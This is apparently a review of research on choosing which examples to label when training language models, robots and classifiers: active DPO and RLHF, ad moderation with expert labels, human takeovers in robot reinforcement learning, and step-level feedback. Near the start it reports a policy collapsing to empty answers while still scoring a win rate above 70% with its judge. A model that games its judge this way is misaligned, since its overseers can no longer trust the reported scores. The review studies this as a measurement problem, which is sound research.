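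This problem did not show up in the win rates. In one run with Beaver, the average length of Gemma-2B's answers fell from 206 characters to zero. By step 500 all sixteen sampled answers were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. This is a reason for some caution about Asghari and colleagues' results, which consist of a few sample answers and win rates from the judge that supplied the labels.

The protection was unreliable, though. When Llama-3.2-3B was trained to follow instructions with DeBERTa as the judge, it lost 9.4 points on average with selected pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones. With Skywork as the judge on the same task, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B each lost more than 9 points on average with both selected and random pairs. Three runs per condition are too few to show how often selection prevents a collapse and how often it causes one.

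Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small models, one selection rule and two sources of prompts. Their study is also limited because it compared performance after a fixed number of training steps and did not measure label efficiency. For Qwen3-1.7B with DeBERTa on harmlessness, for example, both methods ended with a win rate of about 97%, but one may have reached it with far fewer labels.

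The tested rule is also a poor measure of information gain, which is how much further labels would reduce uncertainty. A policy can write varied answers to a prompt because the prompt has many good answers, and a wide gap in implicit reward means that the policy already strongly favours one of the two answers being compared. The published entropy formula also adds up uncertainty over the whole answer without dividing by its length, so it may favour prompts that call for long answers.

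### A rule that looks for new directions

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, had already criticised earlier rules of thumb for DPO, including the one that inspired the rule Oh and colleagues tested, for having no guarantee of working across tasks and models. They also objected to measuring uncertainty with a separate model, because this assumes that every language model needs the same labels.

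Their own rule uses the gradient of the implicit reward, which gives the direction in which the policy's internal settings would have to move to raise the reward of an answer. For each pair of answers, the rule takes the difference g between the two gradients and calculates

score = √(gᵀ V⁻¹ g)

where V is a running record of the directions that earlier labelled pairs have covered. Suppose the policy had only two settings, and V had built up to 100 for the first and 1 for the second. A pair with a gradient difference of length 1 along the first setting would score 1/√100 = 0.1. A pair with a difference of the same length along the second would score 1, so the rule would choose it. The rule updates V after each pick, which stops a batch from filling up with near-copies.

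Lin and colleagues prove that this score limits the error in the policy's estimate of the reward difference. The proof covers very wide networks of a simple type, and they argue that the result also holds for the transformers used in practice.

A real model has billions of settings, so the calculation needs shortcuts. Lin and colleagues take gradients only for a small set of added settings, 1–2% of the model's size, and compress each gradient at random to a fixed number of values, such as 8,192. They also rescale all gradients to the same magnitude, because shorter texts have larger gradients and the rule would otherwise favour them.

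They report that this rule outperformed existing selection methods across several models and datasets. This is compatible with Oh and colleagues' experiments, where selection performed worse, because the two rules have little in common beyond using the policy itself to choose. But it weakens the broader conclusion that selection doesn't help online DPO.

### Uncertain pairs or clear contrasts?

Researchers also disagree on the more basic question of which pairs to look for. Some favour uncertain pairs, because a label one can predict adds no information. Others favour pairs with a large quality gap, because they give a cleaner training signal. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a judge picks the better of two answers only 55% of the time when their true scores differ by 0.2, but 95% of the time when they differ by 3. DPO pushes the policy towards whichever answer the judge picks, so when the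 answers are closely matched, it will often push the policy towards the worse one.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Thirty language models from 12 families each answered about 60,000 prompts, and a rule picked two answers per prompt. A large language model then scored both answers for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the one with the higher average counted as preferred. The researchers used these labels to train an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model.

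The table shows the improvement over the starting model in points out of 100. The middle column is the average of four tests, covering mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and appeal to a judge. Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise any difference below 0.8 points in the middle column or below 2 points in the last.

| How the rule picks two answers | Model trained with DPO | Reward model |
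|---|---|---|
| At random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two answers likely to be among the best (DTS) | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Best and worst, after judging all 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| Likely best and likely worst (DRTS) | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Always the same large and small model (DeltaQwen) | +13.7 | +10.0 |

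For DPO, choosing pairs with large gaps worked best by a wide margin, and choosing the most uncertain pairs was worse than choosing at random. The model did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB than with 60,000 random pairs, a label efficiency of at least 6. The reward model benefited much less, needing about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the full set without active selection, a label efficiency of about 1.5. Uncertain pairs gave the reward model a slightly higher score than random pairs, but the difference was within the noise.

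More than half of DRTS's advantage over random pairs came from one of the four tests, AlpacaEval 2, which uses an automatic judge to estimate which answers people would prefer. The advantage on mathematics was about 3 points. Melikidze and colleagues also tried three other collections of up to 272,000 prompts and two other training methods. DRTS and DeltaUCB stayed among the best throughout. With the two other methods, random pairs did much better than they had with DPO, but only when there were many of them.

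DeltaUCB combines the two approaches. Its ensemble gives every answer a predicted score and a margin of uncertainty, and the rule picks the pair with the largest gap that those margins allow. Here is an invented example:

| | Clear pair | Doubtful pair |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted scores | 3.0 and 1.0, each ±0.2 | 2.0 and 1.5, each ±1.0 |
| Predicted gap | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Largest plausible gap | 3.2 − 0.8 = 2.4 | 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 |
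| Range for the chance that the first answer wins | 83% to 92% | 18% to 92% |

A rule based only on the predicted gap would select the clear pair, while InfoMax would select the doubtful pair because that pair's range is much wider. DeltaUCB also selects the doubtful pair here, but only narrowly. As labels accumulate, the margins shrink and DeltaUCB increasingly selects pairs that actually differ in quality.

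DeltaQwen's result is the hardest to explain if the gains come from informative labels. The method always pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumes, without any judge, that the larger model's answer is better. It still gave the best DPO result in the table. Much of the gain in the DPO column must therefore come from training on strong contrasts, which a developer can sometimes arrange without collecting any feedback. DeltaQwen failed badly at training a reward model and did much worse with the two other training methods, probably because all its contrasts were of the same kind.

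A reward model has to rank answers that are close in quality, including kinds absent from its training data, so it needs varied and uncertain cases. A policy mainly needs a reliable signal of which answers to favour. Under DPO, each labelled pair has to serve both purposes. RLHF can separate them, as Asghari and colleagues do. Their judge compares the pair on which the ensemble disagrees most, and the reward model learns from that choice. The policy then trains on the same pair, on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, and on contrasts from 64 further unlabelled prompts. For every 64 labels, the policy learns from 256 pairs.

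This probably explains why picking uncertain pairs seems to help in one study and hurts in the other. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy without a reward model, and their best attempt was clearly worse than online RLHF. But nobody in these studies has tested the explanation directly by giving the same uncertain labels to both kinds of training.

### A few hundred expert labels in place of 100,000

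Sorting advertisements into acceptable and unacceptable is simpler than writing good answers, and it has produced the most dramatic results. The blog summary by joejoe1313 covers a project that Markus Krause and Nancy Chang of Google Ads described in a 2025 post with the same title. A language model first gives each advertisement a rough label, such as clickbait or harmless. To find confusing cases for the experts, an algorithm then groups the advertisements under each label into clusters of similar ones. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps with a harmless one, the algorithm picks the closest pairs with opposite labels. If there are too many, it favours pairs that cover more of the pool. Some of the experts' labels are used for training and the rest for testing.

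Krause and Chang tried this with two small Gemini models on an easier task and a harder one. They compared it with training on about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers. The table shows Cohen's kappa between each model and the experts, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect.

| Model and task | About 100,000 crowd labels | 250 to 450 expert-labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
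| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved by 55–65%, while the smaller one neither improved nor got worse. The smaller model may already have been close to the best it could do on these tasks, so better data could not help it. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. The often-repeated 10,000-fold reduction comes from larger models in Google's production systems, for which Krause and Chang give no experimental details. In the experiments they describe, the reduction was about 220- to 400-fold.

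Even that range slightly overstates the savings. Two experts rated each example, and testing took a further 250 examples on the easier task and 150 on the harder one, for totals of about 1,300 and 800 expert judgments. With the same test labels added to the crowd side, the ratios fall to about 77 and 125, which are still very large savings.

A more serious problem is that the post has no results for smaller crowd-labelled sets. The baseline had 100,000 labels, but perhaps 10,000 would have trained the models just as well. This is quite plausible, because the smaller model scored almost the same with a few hundred labels as with 100,000.

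The experiment also can't separate the effect of selection from that of label quality. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one, while the crowdworkers agreed with the experts at only 0.59 and 0.41. If a model's agreement with experts rises in proportion to the quality of its labels, better labels alone would have raised the larger model from 0.36 to about 0.49 on the easier task, which is two-thirds of the observed improvement. On the harder task they would have raised it from 0.23 to 0.44, more than the 0.38 it reached. This estimate is crude because kappa may not rise proportionally, but it shows that label quality could account for most of the rise in agreement. Selection may still account for much of the fall in the number of labels.

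Krause and Chang say the method needs both. In their experience, expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts agree with each other at a kappa above 0.8.

Two features of the data complicate the comparison further. About 5% of the crowd-labelled advertisements broke the rules, compared with about 40% of those in the expert sets. A more even mix can help a classifier by itself, and discarding some of the harmless examples achieves this without experts. The expert test labels also came from borderline cases the algorithm had picked, which gives an advantage to a model trained on similar cases. Performance on such a test is little guide to performance on ordinary traffic, where fewer than 1% of advertisements are clickbait.

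Experts labelling a few hundred random advertisements would see only a handful of violations, so choosing which advertisements to label was probably essential. A more interesting test would be whether crowdworkers could do nearly as well as the experts with the borderline cases.

### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| Study | Baseline | What learns from the labels | Rule for choosing | Source of labels |
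|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Random pairs from the starting model | Reward model, which then trains the policy | Disagreement within an ensemble | Simulator trained on human choices |
| Oh and colleagues | Random pairs from the current policy | Policy, directly | High entropy, then a wide gap | Reward models and GPT-5 |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Random pairs from 30 models | Policy directly, or a reward model | Several, of which large gaps did best | A large language model |
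| Krause and Chang | 100,000 crowd labels | Classifier | Borderline cases | Human experts |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of baseline. Oh and colleagues compared selection with random pairs from an up-to-date policy. Asghari and colleagues report a tenfold saving over labels on an outdated policy, but a smaller margin over online RLHF. The tenfold figure therefore overstates the likely benefit of adding a selection rule to a system that already updates continually.

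Oh and colleagues suggest that selection adds little because modern models already learn a great deal in pretraining, and because answers from the current policy are informative enough without it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Asghari and colleagues report a large gain from selection even though they also drew answers from the current policy and used a pretrained model, one larger than any of the four in Oh and colleagues' study. Their method differs in using a separate reward model and a selection rule that targets what that model has yet to learn. They also had up to 200,000 labels, and their method's advantage grew with the number of labels, whereas Oh and colleagues used 10,000 examples for each task.

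Wide gaps worked so well for Melikidze and colleagues but not for Oh and colleagues because their pools of answers differed. Answers from 30 models of very different sizes include excellent and terrible ones. Several answers from one model are likely to be closer in quality, which leaves fewer wide gaps to choose from. The policy's own implicit reward may also be a poor measure of those gaps, especially early in training, when the policy has hardly changed from its starting point.

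Selecting pairs might help more or less when people do the labeling. The preference studies by Asghari, Oh and Melikidze and their colleagues all used AI judges, whose attention doesn't lapse and who take about as long over one pair as another of the same length. People may find selected pairs easier, since choosing between "positive" and "Neutral" is a real decision and choosing between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." wastes their time. But another prompt in Asghari and colleagues' study asked why the US government restricted private gold holdings in 1933. The pair with the least variance was two nearly identical sentences, and the pair with the most was two long answers with different supporting arguments. A careful person would need several minutes and some knowledge of economic history to compare the long answers, which would offset part of the time saved by labeling fewer pairs.

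## Do expert corrections speed up robot learning?

In behavioural cloning, the simplest way to teach a robot, an expert performs the task several times by remote control, and a policy learns to predict the expert's action from the camera images. The robot's movements change what its cameras see next, so one small mistake can take it into situations that the demonstrations don't cover. For example, an expert inserting a memory card into a computer keeps the card straight, so the demonstrations contain hardly any images of a card tilted in the gripper. If the robot presses slightly too hard and tilts the card, its next action is more likely to be wrong too, which can take it even further from anything the expert showed.

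### How small errors add up

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 (fine) and 1 (bad), and the policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert meets. Then

extra cost of copying ≤ εT²

With T = 100 steps and an error rate of ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 × 100² = 100, the worst total possible. A policy can reach this limit. For example, it might always be wrong on the first step and right on the other 99 in the expert's situations, which is an error rate of 1%. If that first mistake takes the robot somewhere unfamiliar and it never gets back, all 100 steps go wrong.

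A more typical policy might have a 1% chance of making a mistake on each step. It would then finish a 100-step task without a mistake 37% of the time. If it never recovers from its first mistake, it spends an average of 37 of the 100 steps off course.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the policy trains on the demonstrations.
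2. The robot runs the current policy. In early rounds, the expert's action can replace the policy's on a random share of the steps.
3. The expert goes through the situations the robot got into and gives the right action for each.
4. The policy retrains on these labels and all the earlier ones.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developer keeps the version that does best in a separate test.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that in step 3, the expert decides whether the robot's action was right and, if it wasn't, what the robot should have done. DAgger needs no rule for selecting which situations the expert labels, because the robot's own mistakes determine them.

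The new limit is

extra cost with DAgger ≤ uεT + a constant

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert does everything after it. If the expert can always repair a mistake within a step or so, u is about 1, and the first term is 1 × 0.01 × 100 = 1 instead of 100. If repairs take five steps, it is about 5. If the robot has smashed the glass it was meant to carry, u can be as high as 100, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than that of plain copying.

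The comparison between 100 and 1 is slightly unfair, because ε means different things in the two formulas. For copying, it is the error rate in situations the expert encounters, while for DAgger it is the error rate in situations the robot's successive policies reach. The robot's situations are more varied, so getting the error rate down to 1% may be harder. DAgger's guarantee also assumes correct labels from the expert, unlimited practice runs in each round and a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

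### Letting the person decide when to take over

DAgger is awkward for human experts because they have to give the right steering angle without feeling its effect while the policy drives the car. If a random draw decides at each moment whether the car follows the expert or the policy, the controls seem to lag. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people tend to overcorrect in these conditions, which makes the labels less accurate. Letting a half-trained policy drive a real car is also dangerous.

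In this version of DAgger, the policy drives until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes over, steers to safety and returns control to the policy. Only the person's actions during these takeovers become new training data. This suits human drivers, but DAgger's guarantee doesn't carry over directly, because it assumes a label for every situation the robot visits. The method also needs someone who can spot danger and react in time.

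Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on weaving between parked cars on a two-lane road. Every method started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 labels, and then received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behavioural cloning. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, as the policy did a larger share of the driving, possibly because the human labels were getting worse. In a test with a real car and simulated obstacles, behavioural cloning had one collision and six road departures, DAgger had one of each, and HG-DAgger had none. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that this test produced too little data to be statistically reliable.

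The researchers also used the takeovers to set a danger threshold. The policy was an ensemble, and they recorded how much its members disagreed each time the driver took over. The threshold was the average of the last quarter of these values. In simulation, runs that started above the threshold had about 12 times as many collisions per metre as runs that started below it. Researchers can therefore use ensemble disagreement to detect danger as well as to select questions, and some systems use it to reduce the number of takeovers.

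### Corrections as a starting point for trial and error

A policy trained with HG-DAgger still imitates people, including their slow or clumsy habits. A robot trained with reinforcement learning can outperform those people because it learns from a reward by trial and error. But a robot that moves at random will almost never insert a memory card, so it may never receive a reward to learn from. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) use human corrections to solve this problem in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Much of the later work builds on their system, HIL-SERL.

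An operator first spends about five minutes recording examples of success and failure to train a classifier that recognises when the task is done. The robot gets a reward only for success. A network called the critic learns to predict the future reward from each possible action, with later rewards discounted. The policy learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly.

The system keeps two stores of data. One starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the other collects the robot's experience during training. When a person takes over, the person's steps go into both stores, while the robot's own steps go only into the second. Each training batch draws half its examples from each store, so human actions appear much more often than they would if all the data were sampled evenly. The critic still scores human actions by the rewards that follow. If a person takes a roundabout route, the reward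 arrives later and counts for less, so the policy can learn a shorter route.

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of 12 tasks. These are some of them:

| Task | Training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable into place | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
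| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

All the tasks except the timing belt took 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Policies trained by imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time on average and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 seconds for HIL-SERL.

For ten of the tasks, the imitation method was HG-DAgger, given as many practice episodes as the reinforcement learning method and a similar number of interventions. For the other two, the imitation method used only demonstrations, because interrupting a whip or a pan flip is impractical. The doubling in success therefore shows how much reinforcement learning can add to a given set of corrections, not how much the corrections themselves add.

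In a smaller experiment, Luo, Xu and colleagues removed the corrections and raised the number of demonstrations to 200. Success fell from 100% to 48% on the memory card task and to 0% on the dashboard panel task, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan. The first two tasks need constant small adjustments, and on them a few demonstrations plus corrections worked much better than many demonstrations without corrections.

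It is less clear whether the corrections also saved human time. At ten seconds each, 200 demonstrations would take about 33 minutes, while somebody had to supervise the robot for much of the 1.5 to 2 hours of training. Supervising did get easier, since interventions became shorter and eventually stopped.

### What people do when they take over

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied how good human corrections are. Eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, and people controlled the arm for roughly 40,000 of them. To grade the actions, the researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task, along with a critic that estimated how far any situation was from the goal.

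People tended to take over after the robot had stalled or lost progress. The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times. Many simulated supervisors in robotics research respond to a single bad action instead, so methods that work well with them may not work with people.

A model based on progress over the previous nine steps predicted 61% of takeovers in data it hadn't seen, compared with 45% for a model based on the quality of the current action. But just 17.5% of the takeovers it predicted happened, so stalled progress is only part of what makes people step in.

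The corrections were surprisingly poor. On average, human actions during takeovers left the robot 3.16 times as many steps from the goal as the best action would have, compared with 1.91 times for human demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers left the robot farther from the goal than when they began. Depending on the participant, the human action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, where choosing between the two at random would give 50%.

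These figures probably understate people's skill somewhat. People took over when the robot was already going wrong, which is harder than starting a demonstration from a normal position. They also had to judge depth from two camera views on a screen. The critic grades each step separately, using a learned estimate that may undervalue approaches that were rare in its training data, such as grasping an object from the left when the reference policy goes to the right.

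Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that the robots' final policies often favored different actions from the ones people had shown them. By the critic's estimate, the robots' actions were at least as good. Copying both the human's and the robot's styles could leave a policy split between two grasps.

### A bonus for human actions

Q-OIL, the method that came out of this study, treats a correction as a hint about what to try. It adds a small bonus, such as 0.025, to the reward for every step under human control. The policy therefore tries actions like the person's more often, but it can stop using them if they don't lead to success. Q-OIL also weakly encourages copying, with a weight of 0.1.

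A bonus like this can easily end up rewarding the mistakes that make a person take over. A critic normally estimates the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. Suppose a takeover lasts 20 steps and each step's reward counts for 1% less than the one before. The bonuses add up to about 0.45, and the critic includes this value in its estimate for the mistake that led to the takeover. If finishing the task is worth 1, the critic then rates getting stuck almost half as highly as succeeding.

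Q-OIL prevents this with two critics, which learn from these targets:

task critic: reward + γ × (task critic's value of the next situation)

optimistic critic: reward + bonus + γ × (task critic's value of the next situation)

Here γ is the discount factor, 0.99 in the example. The policy follows the optimistic critic, but both critics take their estimates of future reward from the task critic, which is trained without the bonus. The bonus can therefore raise the value of a human action by at most 0.025, and it adds nothing to the value of the mistake before that action. As takeovers become rarer, they make up less of the data and the bonus has less influence.

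When Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 in simulation, the two-critic version stayed stable throughout, while the single-critic version performed worse as the bonus grew.

Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs. Q-OIL had the highest success rates and needed fewer interventions than the other methods. On a real robot arm, with one operator and three tasks (putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg), its success rate was 10–50% higher than the other methods', and it required almost 30% less human effort.

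The most informative test used a pretrained vision-language-action model, a large policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It compared Q-OIL with and without the bonus, so any difference should come from the bonus. The robot's success rate at putting a bottle into a backpack's side pocket was 50% with the bonus and 0% without it, over 30 trials. Its success rate at pouring coffee beans from a test tube was 70% with the bonus and 30% without it, over only 10 trials. The backpack task took 17 takeovers with the bonus and 36 without it. These gains are large, but they seem to come from a single training run per method, and an operator's skill and patience can vary between runs.

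### Fumbled takeovers

Poor corrections are a bigger problem when the robot is hard to control. *ROVE* (2026), a study of a humanoid robot with dexterous hands, divides each rescued attempt into three stages. First, the policy runs into trouble. Next, the operator, who wears a motion-capture suit and a headset, adapts to the robot's posture, often hesitating or pulling a hand back. The actual recovery begins in the third stage.

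On both tasks in the study, erasing a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster, a robot retrained on expert corrections with HG-DAgger did worse than it had after learning from demonstrations alone. The retrained robot often hesitated, because HG-DAgger copies the hesitation in the corrections along with the recovery.

ROVE's method trains a critic that gives more weight to the better outcomes in its data. The critic then marks the most promising 30% of movements as good, and the policy learns to favour those. Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard and from 57% to 87% with the toaster. The researchers tested each policy 20 times on the whiteboard and 30 times with the toaster, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the improvement is large.

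### When a rescue makes the mistake look good

Takeovers can mislead a critic even when there is no bonus. Suppose a robot knocks a plug across the table, and a person retrieves it and inserts it 30 steps later. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the recorded return for knocking the plug away is 0.99³⁰ = 0.74. A sensible grasp might also take 30 steps to finish, but if the half-trained robot finishes only half the time without help, its average return is 0.37. A critic that learns from recorded outcomes would assign a higher value to knocking the plug away than to the sensible grasp.

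*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in an earlier method that uses recorded returns. HIL-SERL is less prone to it because its critic estimates what the current policy would do next. Even so, Luo, Xu and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because this makes the critic too optimistic early in training. They found that the robot learned faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise left it to explore.

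ReF-HIL tackles the problem in three ways. A separate critic learns the value of good actions from successful human behaviour, and the main critic is penalised if it rates those actions lower. Up to ten of the robot's actions before each takeover must score below the action that a policy trained on human successes would take. People can also mark a situation as beyond recovery, which fixes its value as a failure. When all three measures were removed, success at routing two cables fell from 95% to 47%, but the test doesn't show which mattered most.

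The ten-action rule depends on people stepping in promptly. The robot makes ten decisions a second, so the rule attributes the mistake only to actions in the last second before a takeover. Participants in the Q-OIL study usually waited until progress had stalled, and by then the mistake may have been several seconds old.

ROVE instead subtracts 1 point for every step and 500 points at the end of the operator's fumbling stage. If the operator fumbles for 20 steps and then needs 60 to finish, the original mistake has a value of about −580, rather than the −80 it would have without the penalty, while the clean recovery keeps its value of −60. When the researchers moved the penalty to the start of the takeover, so that the fumbling counted as part of the recovery, success fell from 65% to 50%. This is only weak evidence that the penalty's position matters, because the difference is three trials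 out of 20.

### Stepping in before the mistake

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea that people who see an error coming could prevent it and have less to repair. Operators wore a headset that drew the robot's planned path for the next 1.5 seconds over the real workspace, and took control when the plan looked wrong. During a takeover, the policy kept producing plans, but the robot did not carry them out. The system paired each rejected plan with the robot's actual movement over the same 1.5 seconds and trained the policy to favour that movement, much as a language model learns from preference labels.

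This method succeeded in 70.3% of trials on average, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger with ordinary takeovers. But the two methods differ in when corrections are made and how the policy learns from them. Another experiment varied these separately, with five episodes of corrections and 25 test trials in each condition. In the table, "late" corrections were made without the preview, "early" corrections were made with it, and "mixed" means three late episodes and two early ones.

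| Task | Copying, late | Copying, early | Copying, mixed | Pairs, late | Pairs, early | Pairs, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a banana | 56% | 56% | 60% | 48% | 56% | 16% |
| Folding a towel | 48% | 40% | 52% | 36% | 68% | 20% |
| Cooking a carrot | 24% | 28% | 36% | 24% | 52% | 0% |
| Putting a lemon in a drawer | 20% | 36% | 60% | 16% | 40% | 12% |
| Average | 37% | 40% | 52% | 31% | 54% | 12% |

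Early corrections barely helped when the policy copied them, but with pairs they raised the average from 31% to 54%. Copying a mixture of early and late corrections did almost as well without pairs, at 52%.

DAgger's logic may explain why the mixture succeeded. A robot needs to see both how to stay on course and how to return to it, and an operator who prevents every error never shows it how to recover. Late corrections provide examples of recovery but can teach the robot to overuse it. Policies trained on late corrections made unnecessary recovery movements, such as backing off when nothing was wrong, about ten times as often as policies trained on early ones.

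The drop to 12% with mixed pairs is harder to explain. Late pairs may teach the robot to prefer retreating in much the same positions where early pairs teach it to carry on. Whatever the cause, developers can't assume that more varied corrections are always better.

The best time to intervene also depends on how serious the mistake would be. Early intervention is most valuable when u in the DAgger limit is large. If the robot smashes a glass, for example, an expert can't demonstrate how to recover. If it only misses a banana, it may learn more from missing and then being shown how to try again.

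### When to copy a correction

Copying can be the faster option when training time is short. Luo, Wang and colleagues compared four methods on a real arm, each starting from the same 20 demonstrations. One of them, SiLRI, combines reinforcement learning with partial imitation of the operator:

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 87% | 17% | 55% | 100% |
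| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 77% | 2% | 37% | 100% |
| Fitting a gear | 38% | 7% | 10% | 95% |
| Plugging into a power strip | 5% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Routing two cables | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

HG-DAgger beat HIL-SERL on every task, the opposite of what HIL-SERL's developers had found. Shorter training probably explains much of the difference. ReF-HIL reached 90% success within 18 to 63 minutes, while HIL-SERL's developers had trained their method for at least an hour and usually longer. Imitation gives the robot a usable policy quickly, but a critic needs a lot of experience before its estimates are useful. The results may also differ because the tasks were different and a rival team ran HIL-SERL on its own robot.

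Continuing to copy people can hold a robot back later in training. ReF-HIL learns the range of actions people take in each situation and lets the robot optimise freely within it. On the cable task, Luo, Wang and colleagues added a constant pull towards the human-trained policy's action. After about 70 minutes, the robot succeeded 45% of the time with the pull and 90% without it, in one run of each. The human-trained policy itself reached 65%. Removing the permitted range raised success at fitting the gear from 95% to 100%, so even that limit can be too strict.

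The quality of the corrections matters just as much. Teegavarapu and colleagues repeated their simulations with supervisors of different skill. When the supervisor always succeeded, most methods learned quickly, and copying the supervisor was competitive. Q-OIL's advantage was largest with the weakest supervisors, who succeeded 42–58% of the time.

A correction can also be useful without being worth imitating. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) treat an intervention as a preference for the person's action over the one it replaced. In one experiment, a robot had to move a sandbag, and the operator either guided it back towards a good path or only moved it away from danger. With the cruder corrections, the success rate fell from 66% to 30% for SiLRI, which partly imitates the operator, and from 68% to 52% for OHP-RL. Pulling a robot away from danger shows that its last action was bad,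 but the pulling movement isn't a good way to pick up a sandbag.

A developer should train the robot to copy corrections when the operator has precise control and reliably knows the best action, or when trial and error would be too dangerous. Copying is also the natural choice when there is no dependable signal of success, because a critic can't be trained without one. Corrections should guide exploration rather than be copied when the controls are clumsy, when several different approaches work, or when the robot needs to become faster or more reliable than its teacher. Exploration requires a robot that can practise safely and a way to tell whether it has succeeded.

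In many projects, the robot will need to copy corrections at first and rely on them less as it improves. OHP-RL makes this shift automatically by giving a correction less weight once the critic's score for the robot's current action is as high as its score for the person's. On a simple bell-pressing task, OHP-RL and a version with a constant target for this weight both succeeded every time, but OHP-RL took 2.4 seconds and the other version took 3.0.

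## Does it help to tell a model where and why it went wrong?

A person who takes over from a robot shows it a better movement but doesn't explain what was wrong with the old one. With a language model, people can also mark the step that failed or write an explanation. Both usually take longer than rating the whole answer, so they are worth the time only if they teach the model more.

### What a learner can infer from each kind of feedback

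In the walking problem, a man would have gone 20 km further at 14 km/h than at 10 km/h. The model's answer had six steps:

1. At 10 km/h, d = 10t.
2. At 14 km/h, d + 20 = 14t.
3. So d + 20 = (7/5)d.
4. So (3/5)d = 20.
5. So d = 33.33.
6. None of the options is correct.

Only step 4 introduces a mistake. Steps 5 and 6 are false, but they follow correctly from step 4.

| Feedback | What the learner can infer | What remains open |
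|---|---|---|
| Verdict: "Wrong" | At least one of the six steps is wrong | Which one |
| Marked step: "Step 4 is the first mistake" | Steps 1 to 3 are right and step 4 is wrong | What step 4 should have been |
| Corrected passage: 3/5 becomes 2/5, and the answer becomes 50 km | What step 4 should have been in this problem | What to do with other fractions |
| Critique: "d is the same as (5/5)d, so taking it from (7/5)d leaves (2/5)d" | A rule that also turns (9/4)d − d into (5/4)d | Whether the learner can apply the rule |

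Training on the verdict makes all six steps less likely, including the three good ones. Good steps also appear in correct answers, so this evens out, but only over many examples.

Verdicts can also reward bad reasoning. The walking problem has four options, so a model that guesses will be right a quarter of the time, and training on the verdict "Right" will reinforce whatever reasoning came before the guess, however bad.

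### Marking the first mistake

In OpenAI's classic test of step labels, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) hired people to rate each step of a model's solutions to hard mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, or about 11 per solution.

The researchers used the step labels only up to the first mistake. For a correct solution, the labels then contain the same information as a verdict on the whole solution, and for a wrong one they add only the location of the first mistake. Both kinds of label also take similar human effort, because without an answer key, a person has to look for the first mistake anyway to judge whether a solution is right.

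The labels trained a reward model to estimate the probability that each step is right. Multiplying these probabilities gives a score for the whole solution. If the reward model gave step 4 of the walking problem a probability of 0.1 and the other five steps 0.98 each, the score would be 0.98⁵ × 0.1 = 0.09. The reward model then picked the best of many solutions from a fixed language model. The experiment therefore shows how to train a better reward model, but it did not use the labels to train the model that wrote the solutions.

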